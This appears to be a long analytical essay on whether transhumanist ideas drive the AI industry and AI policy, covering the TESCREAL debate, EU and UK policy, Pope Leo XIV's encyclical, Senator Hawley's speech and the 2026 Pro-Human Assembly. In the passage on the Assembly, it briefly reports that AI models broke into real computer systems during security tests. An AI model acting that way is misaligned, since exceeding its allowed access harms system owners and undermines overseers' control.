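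This is a good reply to anyone who would have cut the clause as science fiction. It is a weaker reply to Nordmann, whose main target was speculation about human enhancement, and who could point out that the same act ordered a study of self-replicating machines loose in the environment. One correct guess on a list of strange possibilities does not show that people in 2003 could have known which one would prove correct. Ethicists who tried to be specific would probably have written about brain scanning, which Kurzweil expected to bring machines to human intelligence, and missed the training of neural networks on huge quantities of text. Broader questions, such as who may build such a machine and who could stop it, would have stayed relevant for longer.

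Congress could have allowed for this ignorance by requiring someone to review the subject again as the evidence changed. The act provides for regular outside reviews of the nanotechnology programme, but it ordered AI to be studied only once. The committee had delivered its study by 2006, without covering AI.

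## Whether transhumanist ideas steer AI companies and governments

Kurzweil's forecasts entered a federal law in 2003 but changed little of what officials did. Critics of today's AI industry make the much larger claim that transhumanist ideas explain why companies are trying to build superintelligence at all, and that governments have begun to act on the same ideas. For this to be true, beliefs about the far future must influence a company's plans or a ministry's budget, and the evidence is much stronger for some ways this could happen than for others.

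### How a promise becomes a requirement

Sociologists of expectations study how forecasts about a technology affect what people do now. Typically, engineers promise something remarkable. Investors and ministries fund the work because of the promise, and rivals fund their own in case it comes true. Soon many people's jobs and reputations depend on the promise, and they have to deliver what began as a possibility. Moore's law is a familiar example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. Chipmakers came to plan around a slower version of that trend because each expected its competitors to keep up with it. None of the people involved in such a process needs to lie, or even to believe the promise, as long as they think others believe it.

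Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, looked for this pattern in the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. They read official documents, such as the Chinese government's plan of July 2017 and the German strategy of November 2018, and found almost the same story in all of them. In this story, AI is inevitable and will disrupt everything, the country needs it to compete and to improve people's lives, and national leaders must take charge because nobody can be sure how it will turn out. The four governments then describe very different futures, ranging from the French slogan "AI for humanity" to what Bareis and Katzenbach call a cybernetic control system. Because governments spend heavily on these futures, Bareis and Katzenbach think the strategies help to bring them about and make it hard to change course.

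Their method shows what is in the documents, but not what the four governments would have spent without them. A minister who wanted to subsidise industry for ordinary reasons would also call AI inevitable. Hardly anything in the story the documents share is transhumanist. People can believe AI is inevitable and good for exports without having a view on whether humans should become something else.

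Transhumanists did supply one important term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) credits the term to Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel, an early transhumanist, who edited a book under that title in 2007, although a physicist had used the phrase ten years earlier. The term entered the mainstream in 2018, when OpenAI declared that its mission was to make sure AGI benefits "all of humanity". "Deep hype" is the paper's term for how such a promise keeps speculation going by drawing on fiction and uncertainty. The promise is hard to break because investors have no agreed way to tell whether AGI is late, whereas they could easily check a promise to sell a million cars by June.

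### Founders, funders and officials

The personal connections are easier to document, and Émile Torres lists many of them in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that helped DeepMind get its first money from Thiel. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had worked for Goertzel. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was another early investor in DeepMind and later helped start the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was an early effective altruist and became interested in AI partly through Kurzweil and Yudkowsky.

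The best evidence comes from Sam Altman, who wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed giving this credit to a man who wants AGI development stopped, but he was there when the decision was made, and his account agrees with the other evidence.

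In 2023 journalists reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, was funding an institute that placed AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation had also given more than $15 million that year to RAND, a research organisation whose staff helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The RAND connection comes closer to influence over policy than most of those critics cite, because RAND staff worked on the order's text. But they sought reporting and testing of the most powerful models, which a person with no interest in posthumans could also want. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

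In *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Midlane (2025) interviewed Torres about the technology elite's obsession with the far future and why Torres stopped sharing it. Torres said these ideologies deserve attention now because of their influence, citing Elon Musk, who ran the cost-cutting effort known as DOGE, and Vice President JD Vance, who calls Thiel a mentor. Both men certainly had access, but the Trump administration also proposed cutting the National Institutes of Health budget by about 40% for 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people who hope to cure ageing steer the government.

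Jim O'Neill is a more direct case. He had worked for Thiel and run the SENS Research Foundation, which Aubrey de Grey co-founded to study how to repair the damage of ageing. In June 2025 he became deputy secretary of the US Department of Health and Human Services, and from August he was also acting director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He left both posts in February 2026. In office he openly advocated more research on longevity. But in 2024, under Biden, the government's agency for ambitious health research had already announced a programme to extend healthy life. Showing that O'Neill steered policy would require evidence that funding moved after he arrived and would not have moved without him.

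### Who frames the question

Officials who draft a law also decide what to ask the public about it. When the European Commission invited comments on its proposed AI Act in 2021, it had already chosen to treat AI as a set of products with different levels of risk. Respondents could argue that software for sorting job applications belonged at a higher level, but the draft gave them no obvious place to discuss what kind of society AI should serve.

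Oldenburg and Papyshev draw on the political scientist Onur Bakiner's study of 302 responses to the draft Act. He found several competing visions among the respondents, who disagreed with the lawmakers as well as with one another. This is evidence that no single vision had taken over the debate. It is weaker evidence that none shaped the final Act, because the Act kept the draft's basic division into levels of risk.

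In *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) argue that one outlook did win, namely "technosolutionism", or treating social problems as technical ones that the right tool can fix. They compared the Act with the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and its 2025 voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. They point out that technology companies spend more on lobbying in Brussels than any other industry and helped to produce the code meant to guide their own compliance. They also cite the Commission's 2025 action plan, which describes an AI race in which Europe risks falling behind the United States and China.

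If they are right, Silicon Valley has influenced European law a good deal, but not through transhumanist ideas. The Act promises "economic, environmental and societal benefits", and a Microsoft lobbyist can ask for lighter rules without holding transhumanist beliefs.

The Future of Life Institute has closer ties to the movement. Tallinn helped found it, and most of its money came from the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin. In 2021 it asked the EU to extend the draft AI Act to general-purpose AI, which the final Act does cover. But by the time the Act passed, ChatGPT had appeared and many legislators and campaigners with no ties to the movement were asking for the same thing.

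### Gebru and Torres's thesis, claim by claim

Torres and Timnit Gebru group these connections under the acronym TESCREAL. The C stands for cosmism, whose modern adherents, such as Goertzel, look forward to humans merging with technology and spreading through the universe. The R stands for rationalism, which here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong, whose members try to reason better. EA stands for effective altruism, whose followers try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. The L stands for longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

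Gebru and Torres published the full argument in 2024 in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, they relied on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

**Shared ancestry.** Gebru and Torres argue that the seven ideologies grew out of one another and that their followers overlap. In the Tech Won't Save Us interview *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, Torres said that the Extropians' mailing list brought Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Sandberg and Goertzel into contact. Toby Ord, who wrote the reversal test with Bostrom, later helped found effective altruism, and Bostrom's Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. This part of the thesis is well supported, but it fits effective altruism least well, because that movement also descends from Peter Singer's argument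 that people in rich countries should give far more to the poor. Many effective altruists still work on malaria or farm animals, and Torres would not count all of them as part of the broader movement.

**Shared eugenic roots.** Gebru and Torres trace transhumanism back to the eugenicists of the early twentieth century and argue that it inherited their obsession with IQ. Huxley's record and Bostrom's 1996 email partly support them, but this history cannot explain why a company's board approves a new data centre. *Whose Safety?* (2026) draws a more practical conclusion from the thesis, arguing that harms to Black people are missing from the rules by which AI companies decide when a risk obliges them to act. This is largely true of the companies' published safety frameworks, which concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that escapes control. Companies deal with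 discrimination elsewhere, usually with less effect on whether a product is released.

Torres and Gebru hold the ideologies responsible for the race to AGI, and have worded this claim in several ways. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Truthdig, 2023), Torres wrote that the ideologies are "a central reason" why companies are trying to build AGI. Torres accepted that Microsoft and Google want profit, but called this "only part of the picture". The 2024 paper says that the ideologies "drive" the race even though not everyone in it holds them. *TESCREAL*, an encyclopedia entry by Torres, describes the thesis as the claim that the race "emerged out of" the movement.

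These are different claims, because a race can emerge from a movement and then continue for other reasons, just as universities that began as religious foundations now teach students who aren't religious. In the reply to sceptics, Torres proposes testing whether anyone can give an exhaustive explanation of the race without referring to all seven ideologies. Perhaps nobody can, but an exhaustive explanation would also have to include video games, because AI is trained on chips that companies first developed to draw game graphics. Since gamers don't steer the AI industry, the test can show that something belongs in the race's history, but not how much it matters now.

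### Brennan's objection

In the *Asterisk* magazine article *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan replies to the thesis and grants that the acronym captures some shared assumptions. Yudkowsky wants AI research stopped because he expects it to kill everyone, while Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will mean the deaths of sick children it could have saved. Both nonetheless assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that our descendants should spread across the stars. An outsider might want a word for these assumptions, just as a medieval peasant would need the term "liberal democracy" to follow an argument between Republicans and Democrats.

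But Brennan thinks Torres often confuses sharing the premises of a conversation with sharing an ideology. Someone may accept the arguments about dangerous AI and still reject transhumanism altogether. Brennan adds that many people who work on AI have never heard of any of these ideologies.

Torres answers that Brennan and others mistake small differences for large ones. Torres says Yudkowsky's views are almost the same as those of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who leads the accelerationists, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Both men want superintelligent descendants of humanity to fill the galaxy. They disagree about whether those descendants must share our values, and so about whether to build them now or wait until someone knows how to make them share those values. Torres thinks people who have never heard of transhumanism take it for granted, much as most of us believe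 the Earth is round without saying so.

Whether to build now or wait is most of what matters in governing AI this decade. A government that followed Yudkowsky would shut data centres, and one that followed Verdon would make it easier to build more. Donors in American elections are split in a similar way. In 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch a political fund of more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Gebru and Torres place the leaders of both camps in the same bundle, so a legislator can't tell from a donor's place in it whether the donor wants lighter or stricter rules.

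Torres's better point is that neither camp seriously considers never building superintelligence, however safe it became. Officials who hear only from people who disagree about timing may not notice that somebody could object to the goal.

The claim that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist needs better evidence than Torres provides. If people who never mention transhumanism count as transhumanists because they take it for granted, their silence counts as evidence for the claim whatever they believe. One reader of Torres's reply guessed that fewer than a fifth of technology workers want to create posthumans. That was also a guess, but a survey could settle the matter by asking people what they want to happen without using the labels.

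In 2023 Torres defined a TESCREAList as anyone linked to more than one of the ideologies, which would include an effective altruist who buys malaria nets and reads LessWrong. Torres now counts only people who believe we ought to create a posthuman species. The new definition is much more useful, but it makes the causal claim harder to prove, because being on a mailing list or sharing an office no longer establishes that someone qualifies.

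James Hughes and Eli Sennesh went further than Brennan and compared the thesis to a conspiracy theory. Torres replies that the two wrote before Gebru or Torres had published anything on the subject, and relied on a few social media posts. The charge seems unfair to the published thesis, which describes influence exerted openly through books, conferences and investments.

Brennan's most damaging argument is that people worry about AI more than about climate change mainly because they think AI is likelier to cause extinction within a few decades, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Geoffrey Hinton fits this description. He left Google in 2023 to warn about AI after changing his mind about how soon machines might surpass us, and his decision can be explained without any hopes for a posthuman future. If forecasts move people more than ideals do, the way to change what they do is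 to show that the forecasts are wrong.

### Two recent claims of influence

Radford (2025) argues in *Transhumanism is quietly influencing UK tech policy* that visions of joining technology to the human body are gaining influence in British research centres and in Whitehall, often without public debate. Public documents give this some support. In 2021 the Ministry of Defence and its German counterpart published a study of human augmentation as a source of military advantage. The government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has a programme of about £69 million to develop better ways to connect devices to the brain.

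Neither example shows that transhumanists were responsible. Armies gave soldiers amphetamines long before the Extropians existed, and the brain programme's stated purpose is to treat conditions such as epilepsy and depression. Healthy people might later use the technology too, which is a good reason for the public debate Radford wants, whether or not transhumanists inspired the programme.

The influence is easier to trace in British AI policy. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* about the race to "God-like AI", and two months later the government chose him to lead its new taskforce on the most advanced models. His appointment brought the vocabulary of singularity theorists, and much of their worry, into an official body with £100 million to spend. But Hogarth had written the essay to warn against the race. In February 2025 ministers renamed the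 taskforce's successor the AI Security Institute and emphasised crime and national security, while the government's main plan for AI focused on economic growth.

Musk merged his AI firm xAI into SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX sold shares to the public that June. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Nathalie Maréchal (2026) argues that a major part of the pitch to investors in SpaceX's share prospectus rests on the idea that the industry is about to create AGI or superintelligence. She calls the beliefs behind this idea a "cult" and says their followers want to automate away human labour and replace democracy with rule by a few rich men.

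A prospectus is better evidence than a speech, because investors can sue over misleading statements in it. Musk's announcement of the merger also supports Maréchal, since he wrote of extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". But a prospectus is a sales document, and a seller who believed none of this might still include it to raise the price. We also don't know what the buyers believed. SpaceX launches most of the world's satellites and runs a large internet service, and someone could buy its shares for those businesses alone. Maréchal's wider charge, that the believers want to abolish democracy, needs evidence of their intentions, which a prospectus can't provide.

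### Profit, China or the technology itself

The order in which companies began pursuing AGI helps somewhat to separate the influence of belief from that of profit and technical results. DeepMind began in 2010 and OpenAI, initially a non-profit, in 2015, when AGI had no customers and most researchers thought it was a distraction. Belief explains these decisions better than profit does. Meta had employed leading AI researchers since 2013, but Mark Zuckerberg did not announce that the company was pursuing AGI until January 2024, after ChatGPT had shown that systems like it could attract a huge number of users. Profit and technical results explain his decision well enough.

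In a May 2015 email that came to light in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman, one of the company's founders, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". He thought that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. The email supports a claim in *Whose Safety?* that fear of an apocalypse has driven believers to build the technology first instead of holding them back. But Altman's argument depends little on ideas about posthumans, since a person who accepted only that AGI was dangerous and inevitable could reason the same way.

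The most direct contest so far between people with ties to effective altruism and people with commercial interests took place at OpenAI in November 2023, and the commercial side won. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him had ties to effective altruism. Within days nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman returned. The directors' reasons were not purely ideological, though, and many employees were motivated by loyalty to Altman as well as by the value of their shares.

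By then, according to a report cited in the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. The institute, a research group critical of the industry, treats AGI largely as marketing that makes further investment look unavoidable. This explanation fits the period after 2022 much better than the years before it, when there was little to market.

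Competition with China matters most to governments, but it is not entirely independent of the other causes. China's national plan of July 2017 followed the victories of DeepMind's AlphaGo over the world's best Go players, which made a deep impression in China. If Thiel and Tallinn had not funded DeepMind, the plan might have come later or looked different. But Liang Wenfeng, the hedge fund manager who founded the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2023, also says that his goal is AGI, and he has no known link to the Extropians. People can evidently adopt the goal without such a link, though Liang may have adopted it from American companies that had one.

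It seems most plausible that transhumanist ideas helped start the AI race and gave it its vocabulary, but that money, rivalry and working products are now the main things keeping it going. Future events could prove this wrong.

| Main cause of the race today | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Transhumanist belief | Leaders keep pursuing superintelligence even when safer or narrower products would earn more |
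| Profit | Companies quietly drop or redefine AGI once something else pays better |
| Competition with China | American spending and resistance to regulation fall if China slows down or agrees to limits |
| Technical results | Companies with no ties to the movement join after each breakthrough, and all of them slow down if progress stalls |

Several of these causes could operate at once, so a single event will rarely show which ones do. A long fall in AI revenue would be the most informative, because it would distinguish people who are mainly seeking profit from those who want to build superintelligence regardless. Internal documents would also help, especially any that record how executives chose between a profitable product and a step towards superintelligence.

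To test whether transhumanist ideas steer governments, a researcher could compare successive drafts of a rule, find out who proposed each change and who paid that person's salary, and check whether the provision survived after that person left. Historians can trace Brad Sherman's clause in the nanotechnology act because he proposed it in public and members voted on it. An AI policy that officials and outside advisers draft in private is much harder to trace, so governments that want to answer Radford's or Maréchal's suspicions could begin by publishing who funds the experts on loan to them.

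## Religious and populist objections to transhumanism

Radford and Maréchal suspect that transhumanists influence policy, and both want more public scrutiny. Other critics treat transhumanism as an enemy whether or not anyone can trace its influence. In 2004 Fukuyama called it the world's most dangerous idea in a foreign policy magazine, and the term has since reached a much larger audience. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, made Joe Allen "transhumanism editor" of his programme *War Room*. Allen's 2023 book is subtitled *Transhumanism and the War Against Humanity*. In September 2025 a US senator centred a speech on the term, and in May 2026 Pope Leo XIV criticised the idea in an encyclical, a formal letter of Church teaching.

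Some of these critics object to implants and edited embryos, some to the AI industry, and some to successionism, the view that machines may rightly replace humans. A person who only wants a longer life can be accused of supporting all three.

### Leo XIV on limits

*Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent humanity") is Leo's first encyclical. The Pillar's reader's guide, *‘Magnifica humanitas’*, describes it as a text of around 38,000 words on what AI means for education, politics, work and war. Leo does not reject technology, but he wants AI "disarmed", by which he means "preventing it from dominating humanity", as quoted in the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas*. He also wants to free AI from monopolies and open it to debate among people of many cultures.

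Leo's objection to transhumanism is partly about people who will never enhance themselves. He argues that if we treat the human being as something to be surpassed, we will find it easier to count some lives as less worthy. A secular reader can accept this, because it is a prediction about attitudes, but it is hard to confirm. Doctors have spent decades treating the heart defects and infections that come with Down's syndrome, without thinking less of their patients, and the life expectancy of Americans with the condition has risen from about 25 years in 1983 to about 60. Over the same period prenatal testing spread, and in Denmark, which offers it to every pregnant woman, the great majority of those who learn that the foetus has the condition end the pregnancy. People have come to treat those living with the condition with more respect, which a defender of parental choice would cite, but they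 also choose more often not to have such children, which Leo would see as proof of his point.

Leo also argues that care and compassion arise from human limits, because people look after one another when they fall ill, grow old and need help. Non-religious philosophers have made similar arguments. Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argued in *Love's Labor* (1999) that theories of justice go wrong when they treat the independent adult as the normal case. Critical posthumanists agree that nobody is self-sufficient, but they would not share Leo's view that humanity has a special place in creation.

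But it does not follow that we should keep any particular limit. We do not withhold anaesthetics so that nurses can practise compassion, and a cure for dementia would leave plenty of other occasions for kindness. The argument works better as a warning about priorities. A society that saw dependence as a defect for technology to fix might stop paying for the care of people it could not cure.

His third argument, which does not depend on religious belief, is that aligning AI is not enough if a few people choose the morality it follows. If a hundred million people ask the same chatbot whether to put a parent in a care home, the few employees who wrote its guidelines have more influence over family life than most legislators do. Companies have made small efforts to share that influence. In 2023, for example, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write the principles for an experimental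 model.

A critic could reply that the Catholic Church also lets a few people define morality for a billion others. Leo would have to answer that popes receive and interpret moral truth rather than choose it, and this part of his argument does depend on faith. A secular reader who rejects that answer can still want a wider group to decide moral questions, but must accept that the group may decide things Leo thinks are wrong.

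Two other parts of Leo's case rest on religion. The first is his basis for equality. Catholics hold that every person has the same worth because God made each of them in his image, so neither enhancement nor disability can change it. Secular defenders of equality need another foundation, and the dispute between Fukuyama and Bostrom showed that they do not agree on one. The second is the claim that human potential is fully realised in Christ and his Church. The Pillar puts this claim at the centre of the encyclical's case. Christianity does not teach people to be content with what they are. Dante invented the verb *trasumanar*, to pass beyond the human, for what happens to him in Paradise. Peter Thiel, who is a Christian, complained to the *New York Times* in June 2025 that transhumanism does not go far enough, because it changes the body but not the soul. Leo can ask people to accept ageing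 and death because he thinks God will complete what medicine cannot, but people who expect nothing after death have much less reason to accept them.

The difference between religious and secular reasoning matters less for policy than one might expect. Humanists UK's *Humanists pass global declaration on humanism as resistance* sets out the secular humanist position that all technology should remain accountable to human beings and compatible with human dignity, empathy and democratic oversight. The declaration also condemns people who use religious freedom as an excuse for hatred.

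The American bishops acted quickly on the encyclical, setting up an AI task force in September under Oscar Cantú, the bishop of San Jose in Silicon Valley (Christian, *USCCB creates AI task force, citing Pope Leo's urgent warning*, 2026). In November, Cantú warned that time was running out for people to assert control over AI (Christian, *Humans must remain in control of AI, says bishop*, 2026). In *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think* (2026), the theologian Charles Camosy grants that transhumanism has a foothold in Silicon Valley but thinks many people at the AI companies share the Church's outlook.

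### Hawley's common man

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, made the populist case against transhumanism at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington on 4 September 2025. *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People* (Adams, 2025) reports that he said transhumanists want to overcome the "common and ordinary experiences of humankind", including common limits and weaknesses. He concluded that they want to replace the common with something else, "which means replacing common people".

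This argument depends on two meanings of "common". Smallpox was once a common experience, and doctors eradicated it without replacing anyone. Hawley's use of history is also unfair in places. He quoted Julian Huxley's remark that ugly and depressing towns are immoral as evidence that Huxley cared about beauty rather than working people. But working people had to live in those towns, and in the same essay Huxley laments that most human lives have been poor, sick and overworked. Huxley's eugenics, which Hawley also raised, is far better evidence of contempt.

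Senator Josh Hawley's economic argument is stronger. In excerpts his office published in *ICYMI* (2025), he warned that AI will strengthen people who are already the most powerful in the world while millions lose their jobs. He cited a chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. UnHerd (2025) reported that he foresaw "a new kind of caste system", with truckers and cashiers pushed aside and "tech barons" richer than ever.

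None of this depends on transhumanism. A supermarket owner who replaces cashiers with machines is usually trying to save on wages, and may never have heard of transhumanism. Two of Hawley's later bills reflect this, since a transhumanist could vote for both. In October 2025 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed barring minors from companion chatbots and requiring companies to check users' ages. In November he and another Democrat, Mark Warner, proposed requiring large employers to report the jobs they cut because of AI.

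Hawley ended the speech by saying that we are "creatures—not gods", that suffering gives us compassion, and that our limits make us "something better than powerful". This is very close to Leo's view, but Hawley adds the political conclusion that because there is only one God, no class of men may rule over the rest. In another speech, which his office published as *Hawley Keynotes American Compass New World Gala*, he again derived equal rights from the Creator and promised to direct technology towards the welfare of families and labour.

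Other speakers at the conference were ruder. The Daily Signal reported that Rachel Bovard of the Conservative Partnership Institute, a training organisation for conservatives in Washington, jokingly told young men on the "Tech Right" who were tempted by "lab grown CRISPR babies", meaning children with edited genes, to throw away their phones and talk to more girls. At a panel, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller berated Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *MAGA populists call for holy war against Big Tech* (2025), Miller said the AI industry had "virtually no ideological overlap with national conservatism". Miller had himself taught a university course on effective altruism, one of the seven ideologies that Gebru and Torres hold responsible for the AI race. Michael Toscano, who runs the Institute for Family Studies,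 wanted conservatives to learn from labour unions, which have long experience of confronting new machines.

The Daily Signal noted that earlier conferences in the series had discussed technology mostly in terms of censorship and concentrated economic power. *The right's looming war over AI*, an opinion piece in the Christian magazine WORLD, treats the conference as a place that increasingly defines which views are acceptable on the American right. If that is correct, ambitious young conservatives had a reason by late 2025 to denounce transhumanism regardless of their own views.

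### A conservative reply

The American Conservative's *The Severe Downsides of ‘Transhumanism’ Paranoia* answered Hawley and Bovard later that month. The article calls transhumanism "a fringe notion" and argues that it became prominent suddenly because it serves politicians' needs. It claims that conservatives lost their defining enemy when communism collapsed, and that Hawley wants a new one so that he can sell policies that favour unions and restrain business. It says people laugh at longevity enthusiasts such as Bryan Johnson, an entrepreneur who spends large sums trying not to age, and have no need to fear them. It attributes Trump's popularity to concerns about immigration and what his supporters call wokeness.

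The article also objects to Hawley's wish to limit automation. Robots could pick fruit and AI could do programming that companies now give to foreign workers, so automation would reduce a country's need for immigrants. China would also keep developing AI whatever Congress did.

The article is right that "transhumanism" has become too broad to be useful, since it now covers both one man's diet and technological growth in general. But its argument about automation has a large gap. A machine that can replace an immigrant programmer can also replace an American one, and the article does not explain how the American would then earn a living, which was the central question of Hawley's speech. The article therefore weakens his case for blaming transhumanism more than it weakens his complaint about Americans' livelihoods.

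### How the coalition came together

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had lobbied Brussels to regulate general-purpose AI, gave these critics common ground with the left. In January 2026 it brought together about 90 people from the left, the right and the churches at a conference in New Orleans, according to The Verge's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *Keep the Future Human* reports that Anthony Aguirre of the institute told them that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans want AI regulated. That figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because people who want regulation may want opposite rules.

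The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which the institute published in March. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) lists its five themes as keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrated power, protecting human experience, preserving liberty, and holding companies accountable. The institute's *Statement of shared principles on AI* reports that 83% of Americans polled agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 77% that companies must not exploit children's emotional attachment to it. Such statements are easy to agree with when the question mentions no trade-offs.

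The preamble to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* blames companies for a "race to replace" people at work and in private life, and adds that an "influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". Altering humanity and replacing it are quite different aims. James Hughes wants to alter human beings and strongly opposes replacing them, but the phrase groups him with the successionists. The institute had included the phrase in its draft, which is odd given its own ties to the transhumanist movement.

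On 15 September 2026 the institute brought the signatories and their allies to Washington for a Pro-Human Assembly. About 300 people came, according to InfoVaticana's *«Todavía estoy tratando de descifrar cuál es el enfoque correcto»* (2026). The speakers Curi (2026) listed in advance in *Scoop* included the socialist senator Bernie Sanders, Bannon, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety. Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after talking to a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children. Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals shared a panel.

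The Assembly was well timed. AI models had recently broken into real computer systems during security tests, and Anthropic acknowledged four such cases with its own models. The weekend before, leaders of the biggest AI companies endorsed slowing down. Trump called the warnings exaggerated. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, thought companies should police safety themselves and argued that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs on AI* (2026).

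Sanders and Bannon both told the audience that a few rich men had too much power, but they wanted different policies, as Curi reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026). Sanders, who was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence, asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology. He also thought Congress was too slow and preferred executive action, according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026). Combining a treaty with a cutoff would be difficult, because China would have less reason to trust a government that had just cut off its chips, although the threat of a cutoff might persuade Xi to negotiate.

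Cordileone was more candid about his doubts than either politician. Until about a week earlier he had favoured continuing more slowly, with safeguards, but the security incidents had unsettled him and he no longer knew which approach was right. He thought that ideally every country would agree to limit AI, but he feared that China would gain if America slowed down alone. He was certain only that children should have no access to chatbots in their formative years, because they need to learn to form relationships with people.

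Axios did not mention transhumanism in its account of the day. By then the campaigners had found that talking about jobs, children and control drew more people.

### The "empty humanism" objection

Almost nobody describes themselves as anti-human, a difficulty that Matt Blaszczyk, a legal scholar at the University of Michigan, raised a year before the Assembly. In *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy* (Blaszczyk, 2025), he shares the alarm about figures such as Thiel, who hesitated in that same interview when asked whether the human race should endure. But he thinks people use humanist language for nearly any purpose, and that those who use it shape policy more than the few who reject it.

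Some of his examples come from the Trump administration. In January 2025, an executive order made "human flourishing" a goal of AI policy, to be pursued through deregulation. In Paris the following month, Vice President JD Vance promised that AI would never replace human beings, while urging governments to talk about opportunity instead of safety. Companies use similar language. Andreessen writes of "becoming fully human" in his manifesto. OpenAI asked for looser copyright rules in the name of freedom, while the film studios asked for stricter ones in the name of human creativity.

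Blaszczyk calls the legal version "nominal legal humanism". American courts, for example, insist that copyright protects human authors, but this doesn't ensure that they get paid, and publishers and other intermediaries usually collect the money. He similarly criticizes rules on human oversight, which can leave people in the position of the nurse who simply obeys her sepsis alarm.

The Declaration is further evidence for his view. Its signatories include Mustafa Suleyman, who in November 2025, as head of Microsoft's AI division, had announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". Since both Suleyman and Sanders could sign it, the Declaration does not settle whether anyone should build superintelligence.

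Vague language has some merit, though. The Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain liked to tell a story about a UNESCO meeting on human rights in the 1940s, when Julian Huxley ran the organisation. When somebody expressed amazement that champions of opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, the delegates replied that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why". They could leave their reasons aside because they had a list. The pro-human coalition firmly agrees on a slogan and a few protections for children, but agrees much less on what governments should do about the most powerful AI. A useful test of any pro-human proposal is whether some company or politician would lose by it. AI companies would lose a great deal from Sanders's ban but nothing from a call for "human flourishing".

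### The lives that refusal would cost

Transhumanists object that their opponents count only the dangers of acting. Aubrey de Grey often says that ageing kills about 100,000 people a day. At that rate, if campaigners delayed an effective treatment by one year, more than 36 million people would die, most of them after years of illness. Bostrom's "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005) makes the point through a story about a dragon that eats thousands of people every day. Wise men explain that being eaten is natural and that a finite life has dignity. When engineers finally kill the dragon with a missile, the king is overcome by the thought of everyone who died because his people started so late.

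The fable is a serious challenge to Leo and Hawley. Praising limits in general is much easier than telling a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her illness is the source of other people's compassion. Neither man would tell her that, and neither opposes medicine, so they need to explain which limits are worth keeping. The phrase "creatures, not gods" doesn't help anyone decide between a drug that adds five healthy years and one that adds fifty.

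The argument is weaker against the Assembly. Bostrom's missile threatens only the dragon, whereas many of the speakers feared a technology that might kill the people it was supposed to save. The figure of 36 million is also right only if the treatment would have worked and the delay really held it back. The Declaration predicts that "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" will bring unprecedented health. AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins, is one good precedent, and it won its makers a Nobel Prize. Nobody knows whether such specialised tools could defeat ageing as fast as a superintelligence might, so supporters of a ban have to accept that some people could die because of it in order to protect many more.

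### Where they would part

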